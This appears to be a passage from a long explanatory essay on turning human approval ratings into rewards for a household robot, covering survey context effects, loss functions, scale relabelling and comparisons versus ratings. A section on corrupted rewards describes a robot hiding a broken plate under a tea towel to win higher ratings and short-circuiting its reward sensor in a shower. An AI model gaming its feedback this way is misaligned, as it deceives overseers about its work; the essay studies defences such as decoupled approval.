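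Response length and conversational context are two measurable reasons. Longer responses got higher ratings from both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger among readers, who can see at a glance how long a response is. The favourite differed between media for 68% of the questions that made sense only with the preceding conversation, and for 35% of the others.

Listeners also gave ratings about 7 points higher than the people who had held the original conversations, whereas readers' ratings were almost the same as the originals. Similarly, a robot trained on written descriptions of kitchens may not learn what its owner would think on walking into one, no matter how many readers agree.

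### Trade-offs shift too

Standard gamble values did not change in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's experiment, but asking people to trade off risk, time or money instead of giving ratings has context effects of its own.

In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that random starting figures strongly influenced how much people would pay for ordinary goods and how much money they would want to endure slight pain. They called the pattern *coherent arbitrariness* because each person's answers are consistent with one another, although their general level is arbitrary.

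Researchers in Norway found much the same when people traded years of life. Members of a web panel compared ten healthy years followed by ten in poor health with a number of healthy years alone. The first offer was between 10 and 20 healthy years, depending on the group, and later offers moved up or down. Across eight health states, the group with the highest first offer gave values 0.19 higher than the group with the lowest, or 0.37 higher when the analysis included people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. The groups still seemed to agree on how far apart the states were in value.

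A web survey may exaggerate the effect because it has no interviewer to keep people engaged. But the effect also appeared in the conventional version of the task, where starting with an offer of five healthy years instead of immediate death raised values by 0.09.

The value people give a state also depends on which states they valued before it. Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states*, had 1,197 people in Spain value three health states each. In one half of the experiment, the mildest state averaged 0.81 when it came first and 0.92 when it followed the two worse ones. The worst state averaged 0.59 when it came first and 0.44 when it followed the two better ones, and the share of people who considered it worse than death rose from 8.9% to 19.0%.

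Pinto-Prades and colleagues give two reasons why the order of the states affects people's answers. The first is contrast, since a state looks worse after a better one. The second is that people have vague preferences and want to be consistent, which is enough to make the order matter even if their feelings about the states don't change. Suppose someone would accept any value from 0.50 to 0.60 for the better of two states, and any value from 0.45 to 0.55 for the worse. If they start with the better state and answer 0.52, they have to value the worse one below 0.52 to be consistent. If they start with the worse state and answer 0.52, they have to value the better one above 0.52.

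The value people give a gamble for money also depends on the other options presented with it. Bateman and colleagues asked students to rank ten lotteries together with ten certain sums from £2 to £12, and estimated each lottery's value from the certain sums ranked just above and below it. A 40% chance of winning £18 appeared in two sets, once among mostly better lotteries and once among mostly worse ones. Of 154 students, 121 valued it more highly among the worse lotteries, 17 valued it less highly and 16 gave it the same value. *Prospect Relativity* also reports that the available options strongly affect which gamble people choose and what certain sum they consider equal to a gamble.

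### What a better questionnaire can fix

Researchers usually deal with order effects by randomising the order. This works for a simple advantage, such as the one Broukhim and colleagues found for the second response, but not for the effects in the Spanish experiment. There, the mildest state's value rose whenever it followed a worse state and the worst state's value fell whenever it followed a better one, so averaging over orders does not cancel the changes. The two states' average values differed by 0.22 when each came first and by 0.34 across the four orders used. Randomisation would make the gap consistent between surveys, but about 50% larger than it was without earlier questions.

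Randomising the first offer has a similar limit. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of the person's own value (81%) and the first offer (19%), as the smaller Norwegian estimate suggests, and the first offers average 0.5. A state truly worth 0.9 then averages 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.82, and one worth 0.1 averages 0.18. The gaps between such states all shrink by the same proportion, but full health stays at 1 by definition, so the gap between the 0.9 state and full health grows from 0.10 to 0.18. A robot using these averages to decide whether to risk a mild harm would overestimate that harm.

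Giving everyone a common set of states makes raters comparable, because they all judge each state alongside the same others, but it doesn't remove the distortion. If a thousand owners rate the same six kitchens, they all give the one with the broken plate the same distorted 4.8. Drawing each person's set at random from a large collection doesn't help either, because the ranks then depend on what is in the collection, which may contain far more good kitchens than bad ones.

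Bleichrodt and Johannesson suggest that rating scales may be useful only when people value states in isolation, but Hsee's dinnerware study shows the risk of valuing them that way. *Fixed reference items* are a compromise in which the owner sees each new kitchen beside the same few examples. References at the two extremes fix only the range, so ratings can still change, as the broken plate's did even though both sets included the clean and flooded kitchens. Adding references in between also steadies the rank. With examples whose underlying approval is 0, 3, 6 and 9, the broken plate ranks above two of the four, so its rating is 10 × (0.5 × 5/9 + 0.5 × 2/4) = 5.3 every time, close to the undistorted 5.6.

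This assumes the owner compares the kitchen only with the examples on the screen. In the Spanish experiment, states that people had valued a question or two earlier still influenced their answers. Standards from outside the questionnaire may be harder to displace. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* argues that context has less effect on willingness to pay because a question about money makes people think of outside standards, such as the market price of similar goods. The repair bill could serve as such a standard for a flooded kitchen, but an inconsiderate letter has no market price.

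*Anchoring vignettes* are a few short descriptions that everyone rates, so that the researcher can correct for differences between people by converting each person's other answers to a common scale. In the previous section, the owner's partner rated the clean kitchen 8.5 and the flooded one 4. If the partner rates a new kitchen 6.5, that rating is (6.5 − 4)/(8.5 − 4) = 5/9 of the way from the flooded kitchen's rating to the clean one's, which corresponds to a 5 from the owner.

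The conversion is right only if each person uses the scale the same way for the descriptions as for everything else, and if everyone feels the same about the states described. If the partner gave the flood a 4 because floods bother them less, the conversion removes a real difference in taste, as removing a person's offset can.

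## From ratings to a learned reward, and what optimisation does to errors

An owner cannot rate every kitchen a robot may encounter, so researchers train a reward model on the ratings and use its predictions as rewards. Training adjusts the model step by step to reduce a *loss function*, a formula whose value is higher when the predictions fit the ratings worse. Some loss functions preserve the gaps between ratings and others only their order, so the choice of loss function affects which risks the robot will take.

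### Fitting the numbers

The simplest loss is the average squared error:

L = (1/n) × Σ (vᵢ − r̂(sᵢ))²

Here vᵢ is the rating of state sᵢ, r̂(sᵢ) is the model's prediction for that state, and n is the number of ratings. When several people rate the same kitchen, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of their ratings. If three people rate a dirty kitchen 1, 2 and 5, that mean is 2.67. If the loss used absolute errors instead, the best prediction would be the median, 2.

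If people use the scale differently, the researcher can standardise each person's ratings before fitting. The owner's 9, 5, 3 and 0 become 1.45, 0.23, −0.38 and −1.30. Standardising keeps the gaps between ratings in proportion, so the robot still chooses washing by hand over the unreliable dishwasher.

Metz and colleagues apply the squared error to clips of up to 50 steps, and compare each clip's rating with the sum of the predicted rewards:

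L = (1/n) × Σ (v(clip) − Σ r̂(s))²

A rating of 5 for a full-length clip of 50 steps implies an average reward of 0.1 per step. If the task ends after ten steps and the rater still gives the clip a 5, the average becomes 0.5. If raters judge quality regardless of length, the model therefore learns that short clips contain better states. Ratings of single states avoid this problem.

### Fitting the categories

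A squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this assumption by training the model to predict which category a person will choose. The program adds up the predicted rewards over each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. It then divides this range into classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", with boundaries B₀, B₁ and so on. For a clip with a rescaled total R, the probability of class i is

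Q(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

The constant k controls how sharply the probability falls outside a class's boundaries. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip at R = 0.5 has a 62% chance of a middle rating, a 19% chance of each neighbouring rating and about a 0.5% chance of each extreme one. The loss for each clip is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the person chose. For the clip above, it is 0.48 if they chose the middle class and 5.3 if they chose the top one.

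The program sets the boundaries so that the model puts as many clips in each class as the person did. If someone called 10 of 100 clips good, the boundary lies midway between the tenth and eleventh highest predicted totals. This allows for severe and generous raters without standardising their ratings. Because raters don't specify the distance between "neutral" and "good", it depends on the model's predictions and on how many clips fell in each class.

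White and colleagues varied the number of classes. With simulated ratings, more classes helped a two-legged walking robot but hurt a four-legged one. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. They suggest that people find it hard to give each class a clear meaning when there are many. They also acknowledge that their method is not designed to distinguish clips within a class, so the learned reward function may be coarse.

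Kharyal and colleagues make the stronger criticism that the loss draws every clip in a class towards the midpoint between its boundaries. An owner might call both a spotless kitchen and a merely tidy one "good", and the loss would push their predicted rewards together. The effect differs in the end classes. With the five equal classes above, the probability of a top rating rises from 76% at the midpoint of the top class to 92% at its upper end, so the loss pushes top-rated clips towards the top of the range. In either case, the formula determines the spacing between rewards, although the rater gave no information about it.

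### Fitting the order

The ranking method of Kharyal and colleagues, which compares one clip from each class at a time, has this loss:

L = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − class)²

Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model's predictions rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and it falls to zero when the model puts all three in the right order. Ordinary ranks would make training difficult, because a small change in a prediction doesn't change them unless two clips swap places. The program therefore uses *soft ranks*, which can be fractional and change gradually with the predictions.

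Kharyal and colleagues proved that, if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true reward function, the reward functions that minimise their loss are exactly those that rank every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. The true reward function is always among them, whereas minimising White and colleagues' loss can exclude it.

This guarantee does not determine which gambles the robot should take. If the owner sorts single pictures of the four kitchens into four classes, approvals of 9, 5, 3 and 0 fit, but so do their squares, and the robot's choice about the dishwasher depends on which set it learns. Ratings of longer clips narrow the possibilities. In the earlier two-evening example, a broken plate on both evenings was worth slightly more than a clean kitchen followed by a flood, but squaring the approvals reversed this. An owner who put the first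 clip in a higher class would rule out the squares. Sorting clips can therefore give some information about the gaps between approvals, provided that the owner judges each clip by its total reward.

In experiments with simulated ratings, the ranking method learned faster or reached higher returns than White and colleagues' method on all three tasks where both used the same fixed dataset. Kharyal and colleagues then asked eight people to rate 100 clips in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. Participants chose how many classes to use and used between 4 and 12, and some put only one clip in a class. The ranking method still led to significantly better learning in both tasks, and its results were only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. The researchers measured success by each simulator's built-in reward function, but participants did not always follow it and often gave different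 ratings to clips with similar returns.

### Splitting scores into good and bad

Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, takes another approach to the scores from 0 to 10 that they collected for the button-pressing robot. It divides each person's scores into a good group and a bad group. For the first 20 scores, anything above the person's average counts as good. After that, STEADY puts each new score in whichever group makes the two groups further apart. If a score could plausibly belong to either, it also moves outlying scores between the groups to reduce the overlap.

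Each score then becomes +1 or −1, multiplied by a weight. A score more extreme than its group's average gets a weight above 1, and a score between the two groups' averages gets a smaller weight. If the good group averages 7 and the bad group averages 3, a 9 would become a strong reward and a 6 a weak one.

The researchers trained a separate model on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Possible returns ranged from −50 to 14. Models trained with STEADY had an average return 4.22 higher than models trained on other people's good-or-bad labels and 5.12 higher than models trained on the raw scores. Training on raw scores therefore worked slightly worse than training on labels, and the extra information in the scores helped only after processing.

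It is less clear which part of STEADY was responsible. Treating every score above five as good and the rest as bad gave returns 4.99 lower than STEADY's. Comparing each score with the average of the last 20 gave returns 6.07 lower, so a cut-off that adapts to the rater is not enough by itself. Yu and colleagues tested only a learner that follows feedback on individual actions. A robot that adds up state ratings might not benefit in the same way, since STEADY would still turn some of a person's first 20 scores into punishments even if that person saw only good kitchens.

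### Ratings against other kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues compared ratings with other sources of reward by simulating six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They calculated the feedback from known reward functions, with 10,000 clips or descriptions for each type. For ratings, they divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals and numbered them from 1 to 10.

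No type of feedback was best everywhere, but *descriptive feedback* was generally among the best. The researchers produced it by grouping similar pairs of states and actions and giving the model each group's average reward. This is closer to an approval rating of a state than their ratings of clips are, because it attaches a number directly to one kind of situation. The comparison somewhat favoured descriptive feedback, which contained exact averages, while the ratings had only ten levels. The researchers warn that descriptive feedback would be hard to collect from people.

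They then added random errors to the feedback. Descriptive feedback was robust to these errors, but the reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true ones. A little noise sometimes improved the agent's performance, especially with corrections, in which the simulated user supplies a better version of a clip. Because every error was random, the experiment doesn't cover the systematic effects of wording and context on real raters.

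An accurate reward model did not guarantee a good agent. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the predicted rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, yet the agent performed poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the correlation was low, but the agent came close to expert performance. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, which may explain the humanoid result. A correlation averages over many states, but an agent seeks out those with the highest predicted rewards, and a few large errors there can do much more damage.

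### Relabelling the scale

When several people rate a state, the average depends on the number assigned to each answer category. Suppose three people rate a kitchen with a broken plate 3, 3 and 3 on a five-point form, and a dirty kitchen 1, 2 and 5. The kitchen with the broken plate has the higher average, 3 against 2.67. If the top category is really worth 8, the same answers give the dirty kitchen an average of 3.67, and the order reverses.

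Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem undermines nearly all comparisons of average happiness. In one example, 20% of group A are "very happy", 25% "pretty happy" and 55% "not too happy", compared with 15%, 30% and 55% of group B. Group A looks happier whatever numbers a researcher gives the three answers. But each answer covers a range of feelings, so researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve and estimate its centre. If the boundaries between the answers are at 0 and 1, the estimated averages are −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B, which makes B look happier. The ranking reverses because group A has more people at the top but no fewer at the bottom, so its curve must be wider, and a wider curve implies more misery within "not too happy".

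The bell curve is only one way of assigning numbers to happiness. Bond and Lang show that whenever two groups' curves have different widths, stretching one end of the scale far enough will reverse the order of their averages. In the published version, *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), they tested nine prominent areas of happiness research, and none met the conditions for a ranking that holds without assumptions about the shape of the curve.

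The same argument applies when a robot averages a state's ratings across people or averages the outcomes of a gamble. Using medians would solve the problem for ratings across people, because relabelling never changes which of two states has the higher median rating. Medians would not help with gambles. If a dishwasher floods the kitchen 45% of the time, its median outcome is a clean kitchen, so a robot that compared medians would ignore the risk of flooding.

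One reply is that reversals are possible only under particular conditions. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) responded to Bond and Lang in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research*, and later work builds on their test for reversals. This kind of test compares the share of ratings above each point on the scale. If one kitchen has the larger share at every point, no relabelling can reverse the averages. In the five-point example, the broken plate has more ratings above 1 and above 2, but the dirty kitchen has more above 3, so a reversal is possible.

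The test covers the recorded answers but misses differences within a category, and those differences produced the odd result for groups A and B. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, checked such differences by asking people for a life-satisfaction category and then for their exact position within it. The extra detail made no significant difference to the estimated effects of characteristics such as unemployment. They also cite work by Liu and Netzer that uses response times, since people tend to answer faster when their feeling is further from the boundary between two categories.

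*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the useful question is how close ratings come to equal steps, because small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured this closeness with a number C, which is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when the whole scale collapses into a single jump:

C = √(variance of the steps / largest possible variance)

They surveyed 1,268 people in Britain and estimated C in four ways. In the first, people rated their height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall" and later gave it in feet and inches, which showed how many centimetres each step covered. The second was a similar test using weight. In the third, the researchers told half the participants to treat the steps of a life-satisfaction scale as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's. In the fourth, people used sliders to show how they had spaced the scale. The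 estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, although the methods differed on which steps were wider.

The researchers then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 20% of the results could change direction under some relabelling with C below 0.15, compared with about 60% if any relabelling was allowed. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. For example, the estimated importance of unemployment relative to income could vary tenfold under mild relabelling.

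A robot weighing risks needs these relative sizes. On the owner's scale from 0 to 10, suppose each step below 5 is really worth 0.88 and each step above it 1.12. Then C is only 0.04, well below any survey estimate. The broken plate is now worth 4.4 and the clean kitchen 8.88, so the dishwasher that works half the time averages 4.44 and the robot switches to it. If the dishwasher worked only one time in five, C would have to reach about 0.22 to change the decision. Treating the steps as equal may therefore work when one option is clearly better, but lead to the wrong choice when the options are nearly tied.

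Bond and Lang suggest that tying a scale to some measured outcome could in principle solve the problem, but warn that different outcomes may lead to different conclusions. For the robot, the natural outcome is the owner's choice between gambles. The researcher could use a few standard gambles on states spread along the scale to find how much each part of it is worth to the owner, then adjust all the other ratings to match.

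### Where zero lies

Even if the steps between ratings are equal, they don't determine where zero lies, and the position of zero can affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot can leave the kitchen dirty and receive the owner's rating of 3 every evening for ever. At γ = 0.9, this is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If it cleans the kitchen, it receives 9 once and the task ends, so it leaves the kitchen dirty. Subtracting 5 from every rating changes these values to −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 and 4, and the robot cleans.

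Subtracting a constant lowers the value of a course of action that never ends by ten times as much as one that ends at once. Subtracting too much creates a different problem, as the next table shows. In that example, cleaning requires two more evenings in a dirty kitchen, and the robot can also end the task immediately by causing a flood.

| Ratings | Leave it dirty for ever | Clean after two evenings | Flood the kitchen now | Robot's choice |
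|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 30 | 12.99 | 0 | Leave it dirty |
| Minus 5 | −20 | −0.56 | −5 | Clean |
| Minus 10 | −70 | −14.11 | −10 | Flood |

Standardisation sets zero at the average rating, which depends on which pictures the owner rated. With one picture of each kitchen, the average is 4.25 and the robot in the first example cleans. With seven pictures of floods instead of one, the average falls to 1.7. Before dividing by the standard deviation, leaving the kitchen dirty is then worth 13 and finishing is worth 7.3, so the robot never finishes.

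Methods that fit categories or order do not determine the reward's zero point when every clip has the same length. Adding a constant to the reward for each step raises every clip's total equally, which changes neither the rescaled totals nor the ranks, so the loss stays the same. When Yu and colleagues tested raw scores, they had to set the zero point by hand. They subtracted five from every score because their learner performs poorly without negative feedback.

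The owner can avoid the problem by still counting the kitchen's rating after the robot has finished. A clean kitchen is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, against 30 for a dirty one. Subtracting 5 from each rating changes these values to 40 and −20, and the robot cleans with or without the subtraction. This also matches what the owner cares about, since the kitchen still exists when the robot stops work.

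### Choosing the luckiest rating

A robot that picks the state with the highest rating tends to pick one that was rated too high, even though random errors cancel in an average over many states. Suppose 100 kitchens are all worth 5, and each has one rating with a normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 ratings will be about 7.5 on average. With 10,000 kitchens it will be about 8.9, so the overestimate grows as the robot searches more widely.

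Averaging ratings from four independent raters halves the standard deviation of the errors, which halves the overestimate from 2.5 to 1.25. Halving it again would take 16 raters.

When all the kitchens are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the robot picks. Rating errors matter when a better kitchen gets an unremarkable rating. If we add a kitchen worth 7 to the 100 ordinary ones, and its rating contains the same kind of error, the robot will pick it only about 32% of the time, because one of the ordinary kitchens usually gets a higher rating by luck. With four raters per kitchen, the robot picks the better one about 91% of the time.

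A reward model can reduce such errors by pooling ratings of similar kitchens, which has much the same effect as adding raters. It can also shrink extreme ratings towards the average in proportion to their unreliability. If half the variation in ratings is noise and the average is 5, a rating of 8.5 suggests a true value of about 6.75. Shrinking every rating by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, but shrinking less reliable ratings more can stop the robot from giving up a well-tested option for one that a single rater happened to love.

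### Errors that belong to the state

Adding more raters does not help if they all make the same mistake about a state. Suppose the robot breaks a plate and a tea towel covers the pieces. Everyone who sees the photograph gives the kitchen a 9, although the owner would give it a 5 after lifting the towel. A robot trained on such ratings could learn to cover broken plates, since a covered plate is rated four points higher than a visible one.

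Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied errors of this kind mathematically. In their model, each state s has a true reward and a *corruption function*, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s))

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The corruption function turns every true reward in the shower into 1, the top of the scale, and leaves the reward unchanged in most other states.

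Everitt and colleagues first proved that a robot cannot learn the true reward if any corruption is possible. They imagine one world where the observed rewards are correct and another where the true reward in every state is 1 minus the observed reward. The robot observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. As a result, every policy's worst-case regret (the reward it loses compared with a robot that knows the true reward) is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

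Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can fail even if most states are free of corruption, which is a reasonable assumption because nobody expects an owner's ratings to be exactly backwards. They constructed cases with only two corrupt states in which even an agent that allows for corruption settles permanently in a state with the lowest true reward, because it has no evidence about which observations are false. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it loses 0.99 per step on a scale from 0 to 1.

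This happens because a standard reinforcement learning agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower damages the sensor, all observations of the shower come from a damaged sensor, and the agent has no other observations to check them against. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, an owner at a desk can rate a picture of the robot in the shower, and the robot can receive the rating while its sensor is dry.

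They proved that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can reach all the states and can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. Here q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If q = 1, three states are enough. For example, if observations of a kitchen from three states give 5, 5 and 9, at most one is wrong, so the true reward must be 5.

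Approval ratings of imagined states, as in ReQueST, have the same advantage, because the owner gives them before anything in the state can interfere with the judgement.

The theorem does not cover the tea towel case, because it assumes that errors depend on where an observation comes from, not on which state it is about. That assumption is plausible for faulty sensors, but Everitt and colleagues note that human misjudgement probably needs different ones. If the owner rates the kitchen from the sofa, the office and the garden, but uses the same photograph each time, all three ratings will be 9. A majority vote helps only if the ratings are based on different evidence, such as a recording of the crash or a count of the plates in the cupboard.

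When no such evidence is available, the designer can limit how hard the robot searches for high ratings. Everitt and colleagues examined *quantilisation*, in which an agent picks at random from many highly rated options instead of taking the best one. Suppose 100 kitchens have ratings of 8 or more, and five of those ratings are false. If the false ratings are the highest, a robot that maximises its rating will always choose a falsely rated kitchen. A robot that picks at random from the 100 will choose one only 5% of the time, although it usually misses the best of the correctly rated kitchens. The method works well only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

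Some of the same researchers later applied decoupling to ratings of actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) collected approval separately from the agent's behaviour, so that an action that interferes with the feedback does not raise its own rating. They proved that the agent gains nothing by tampering for a natural class of corruption functions, and their algorithms also worked in complex three-dimensional environments.

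## Ratings compared with pairwise comparisons

An owner who can't decide whether to rate a dirty kitchen 3 or 4 may still be sure that it is worse than a kitchen with a broken plate. A pairwise comparison requires only that judgement, so an owner's tendency to give high ratings doesn't affect it. But a single comparison doesn't show how much worse the dirty kitchen is, and a robot needs that information to choose between actions when outcomes are uncertain.

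### Turning choices into rewards

The usual way to get rewards from comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns differences in hidden scores into probabilities of winning a comparison:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is an item's hidden score. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%.

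Suppose the owner prefers the broken plate to the dirty kitchen 73% of the time, the clean kitchen to the broken plate 88% of the time, and the broken plate to the flood 92% of the time. Under the model, these percentages correspond to gaps of 1, 2 and 2.5. The broken plate is 2.5/4.5, or 5/9, of the way from the flood to the clean kitchen, which matches the owner's underlying approval. If the formula is right, choices alone can produce an interval scale.

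In pairwise comparisons, all the information about how much more the owner approves of one state than another comes from inconsistency in the owner's choices. If the owner preferred a broken plate to a flood every time, we could infer that the gap was large, but not how large.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the formula to pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps, whereas the regret models described earlier would score it by the quality of its decisions. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips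 with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

They asked people for comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Researchers still rely on this view. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026), for example, assumes that people struggle to give numerical scores but can put items in order reliably.

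Christiano and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores. The scores were each clip's true total reward, supplied by a program rather than by people. In the simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the scores hard to predict. In Atari video games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. The test therefore shows that badly scaled scores are hard to learn from, whether they come from a person or a program.

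They also found that comparing two clips was far more useful than comparing two single frames, although less useful per frame. Someone who compares single states may therefore need to make many more comparisons.

### Fewer mistakes per answer

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that when people supply the answers, scores do not necessarily contain all the information that comparisons do, even though any set of scores implies an order. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers and assigned each worker at random to one of two versions. In one version, workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two American cities. In the other, they saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. The researchers then converted the scores into orderings and counted the errors, treating a tie between two scores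 as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
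| Relevance of search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The two tasks marked with an asterisk have no right answer, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

In every task, people made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two items by mentally scoring each one and checking which score is higher. Comparing was also faster, though this may be partly because a pair needs only one answer and scoring both items needs two.

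The tasks most like approval, judging taglines and search results, showed some of the smallest differences between ratings and comparisons. Estimating distances and areas requires people to convert an impression into miles or percentages, which many do badly. An owner rating a kitchen doesn't have to make this kind of conversion, so the result for distances probably exaggerates how much worse approval ratings are than comparisons.

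Comparisons produce fewer errors per answer, but each one also provides less information, so the error rate alone does not show which format is better overall. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format can recover the items' true qualities. They assumed that a score is the item's quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σc. For comparisons, they used the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σo to the difference in quality between two items, and the person picks whichever item then seems better.

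With d items and n answers spread evenly, the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee is

scores: d × σc² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × d × σo² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σo² / n

If the owner gives 100 ratings spread over four kitchens with σc = 2, the squared error is 4 × 4/100 = 0.16, so a typical error is 0.4 points.

The number κ is the probability that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, multiplied by the probability that it loses, so it depends on how far apart the items can be. When the gap is so wide that the better item almost never loses, κ is close to zero and the guarantee for comparisons becomes very weak. The same problem arises with the owner who always prefers the broken plate to the flood.

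With both ratings and pairwise comparisons, the error grows in proportion to the number of items and shrinks in proportion to the number of answers. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise in each answer, not on the number of answers. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extended this result to a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

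However, the theorem doesn't establish exactly how low the noise must be. Even when κ takes its largest possible value, 0.25, the lower and upper limits for comparisons are 0.0002 and 80 times dσo²/n. The theorem can guarantee an advantage for comparisons only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. Shah and colleagues advise researchers to measure the noise first, using a few questions with known answers. Questions about approval have no known answers, so a researcher would have to repeat questions instead.

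The choice of pairs also affects the error. If people compare items within two separate groups and only one pair links the groups, the guaranteed average error per item grows with the square of the number of items instead of in proportion to it. For example, an owner might compare many pairs of kitchens, many pairs of gardens, and only one kitchen with one garden. A robot's choice between cleaning the kitchen and weeding the garden would then depend heavily on that one answer.

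To see when scores are still more accurate than comparisons, Shah and colleagues repeatedly pooled the answers of five workers per format on three tasks. They put the estimates and the true values on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the average squared error. Comparisons gave a smaller error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and musical pitch (0.444 against 0.508). Scores gave a smaller error for spelling mistakes, but the difference was too small to mean much (0.350 against 0.358). The error rates for single answers on the spelling task were fairly similar, at 40% and 46%, so the extra information in the scores roughly made up for their extra noise. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

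### When the rater's bias is in both formats

If ratings contain a systematic bias, comparisons help only if they avoid it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied this for an agent that takes one action in each situation, so it has no later rewards to add up. In their model, the average rating of an action is a distorted version of its true reward, which can stretch or squeeze the scale but never changes the order.

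If, for example, the average rating is the square of the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, two poor actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which makes them harder to tell apart. Ji and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the reward an agent loses by learning from n such ratings shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4). With n comparisons, the loss is guaranteed to shrink at about 1/n^(1/2). Halving the worst-case loss therefore takes at least 16 times as many ratings, but only about four times as many comparisons.

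This advantage follows from the assumption that only the ratings are distorted. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to comparisons, they found that choosing between two actions takes fewer than 0.25σ² times as many ratings as comparisons, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer answers whenever σ² is 4 or less. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 4 means a standard deviation twice the length of the scale, so almost any real rater meets this condition.

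Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are probably less biased when they compare than when they rate. Shah and colleagues' experiments support the narrower claim that comparisons are less noisy, but they did not measure whether the same distortion appears in both formats. The theory also covers a task in which the agent only has to find the best action in each situation, so knowing the order of the actions is enough. Squared ratings would create a further problem for an agent choosing between gambles, which it would misjudge even with unlimited data.

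### The same responses in a different order

People's ratings and comparisons can also disagree about which item is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses from a language model. Thirteen people rated each response from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the responses in each pair and could call them equal. The order implied by the ratings matched the comparison for only 40.6% of pairs.

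Most of these disagreements involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

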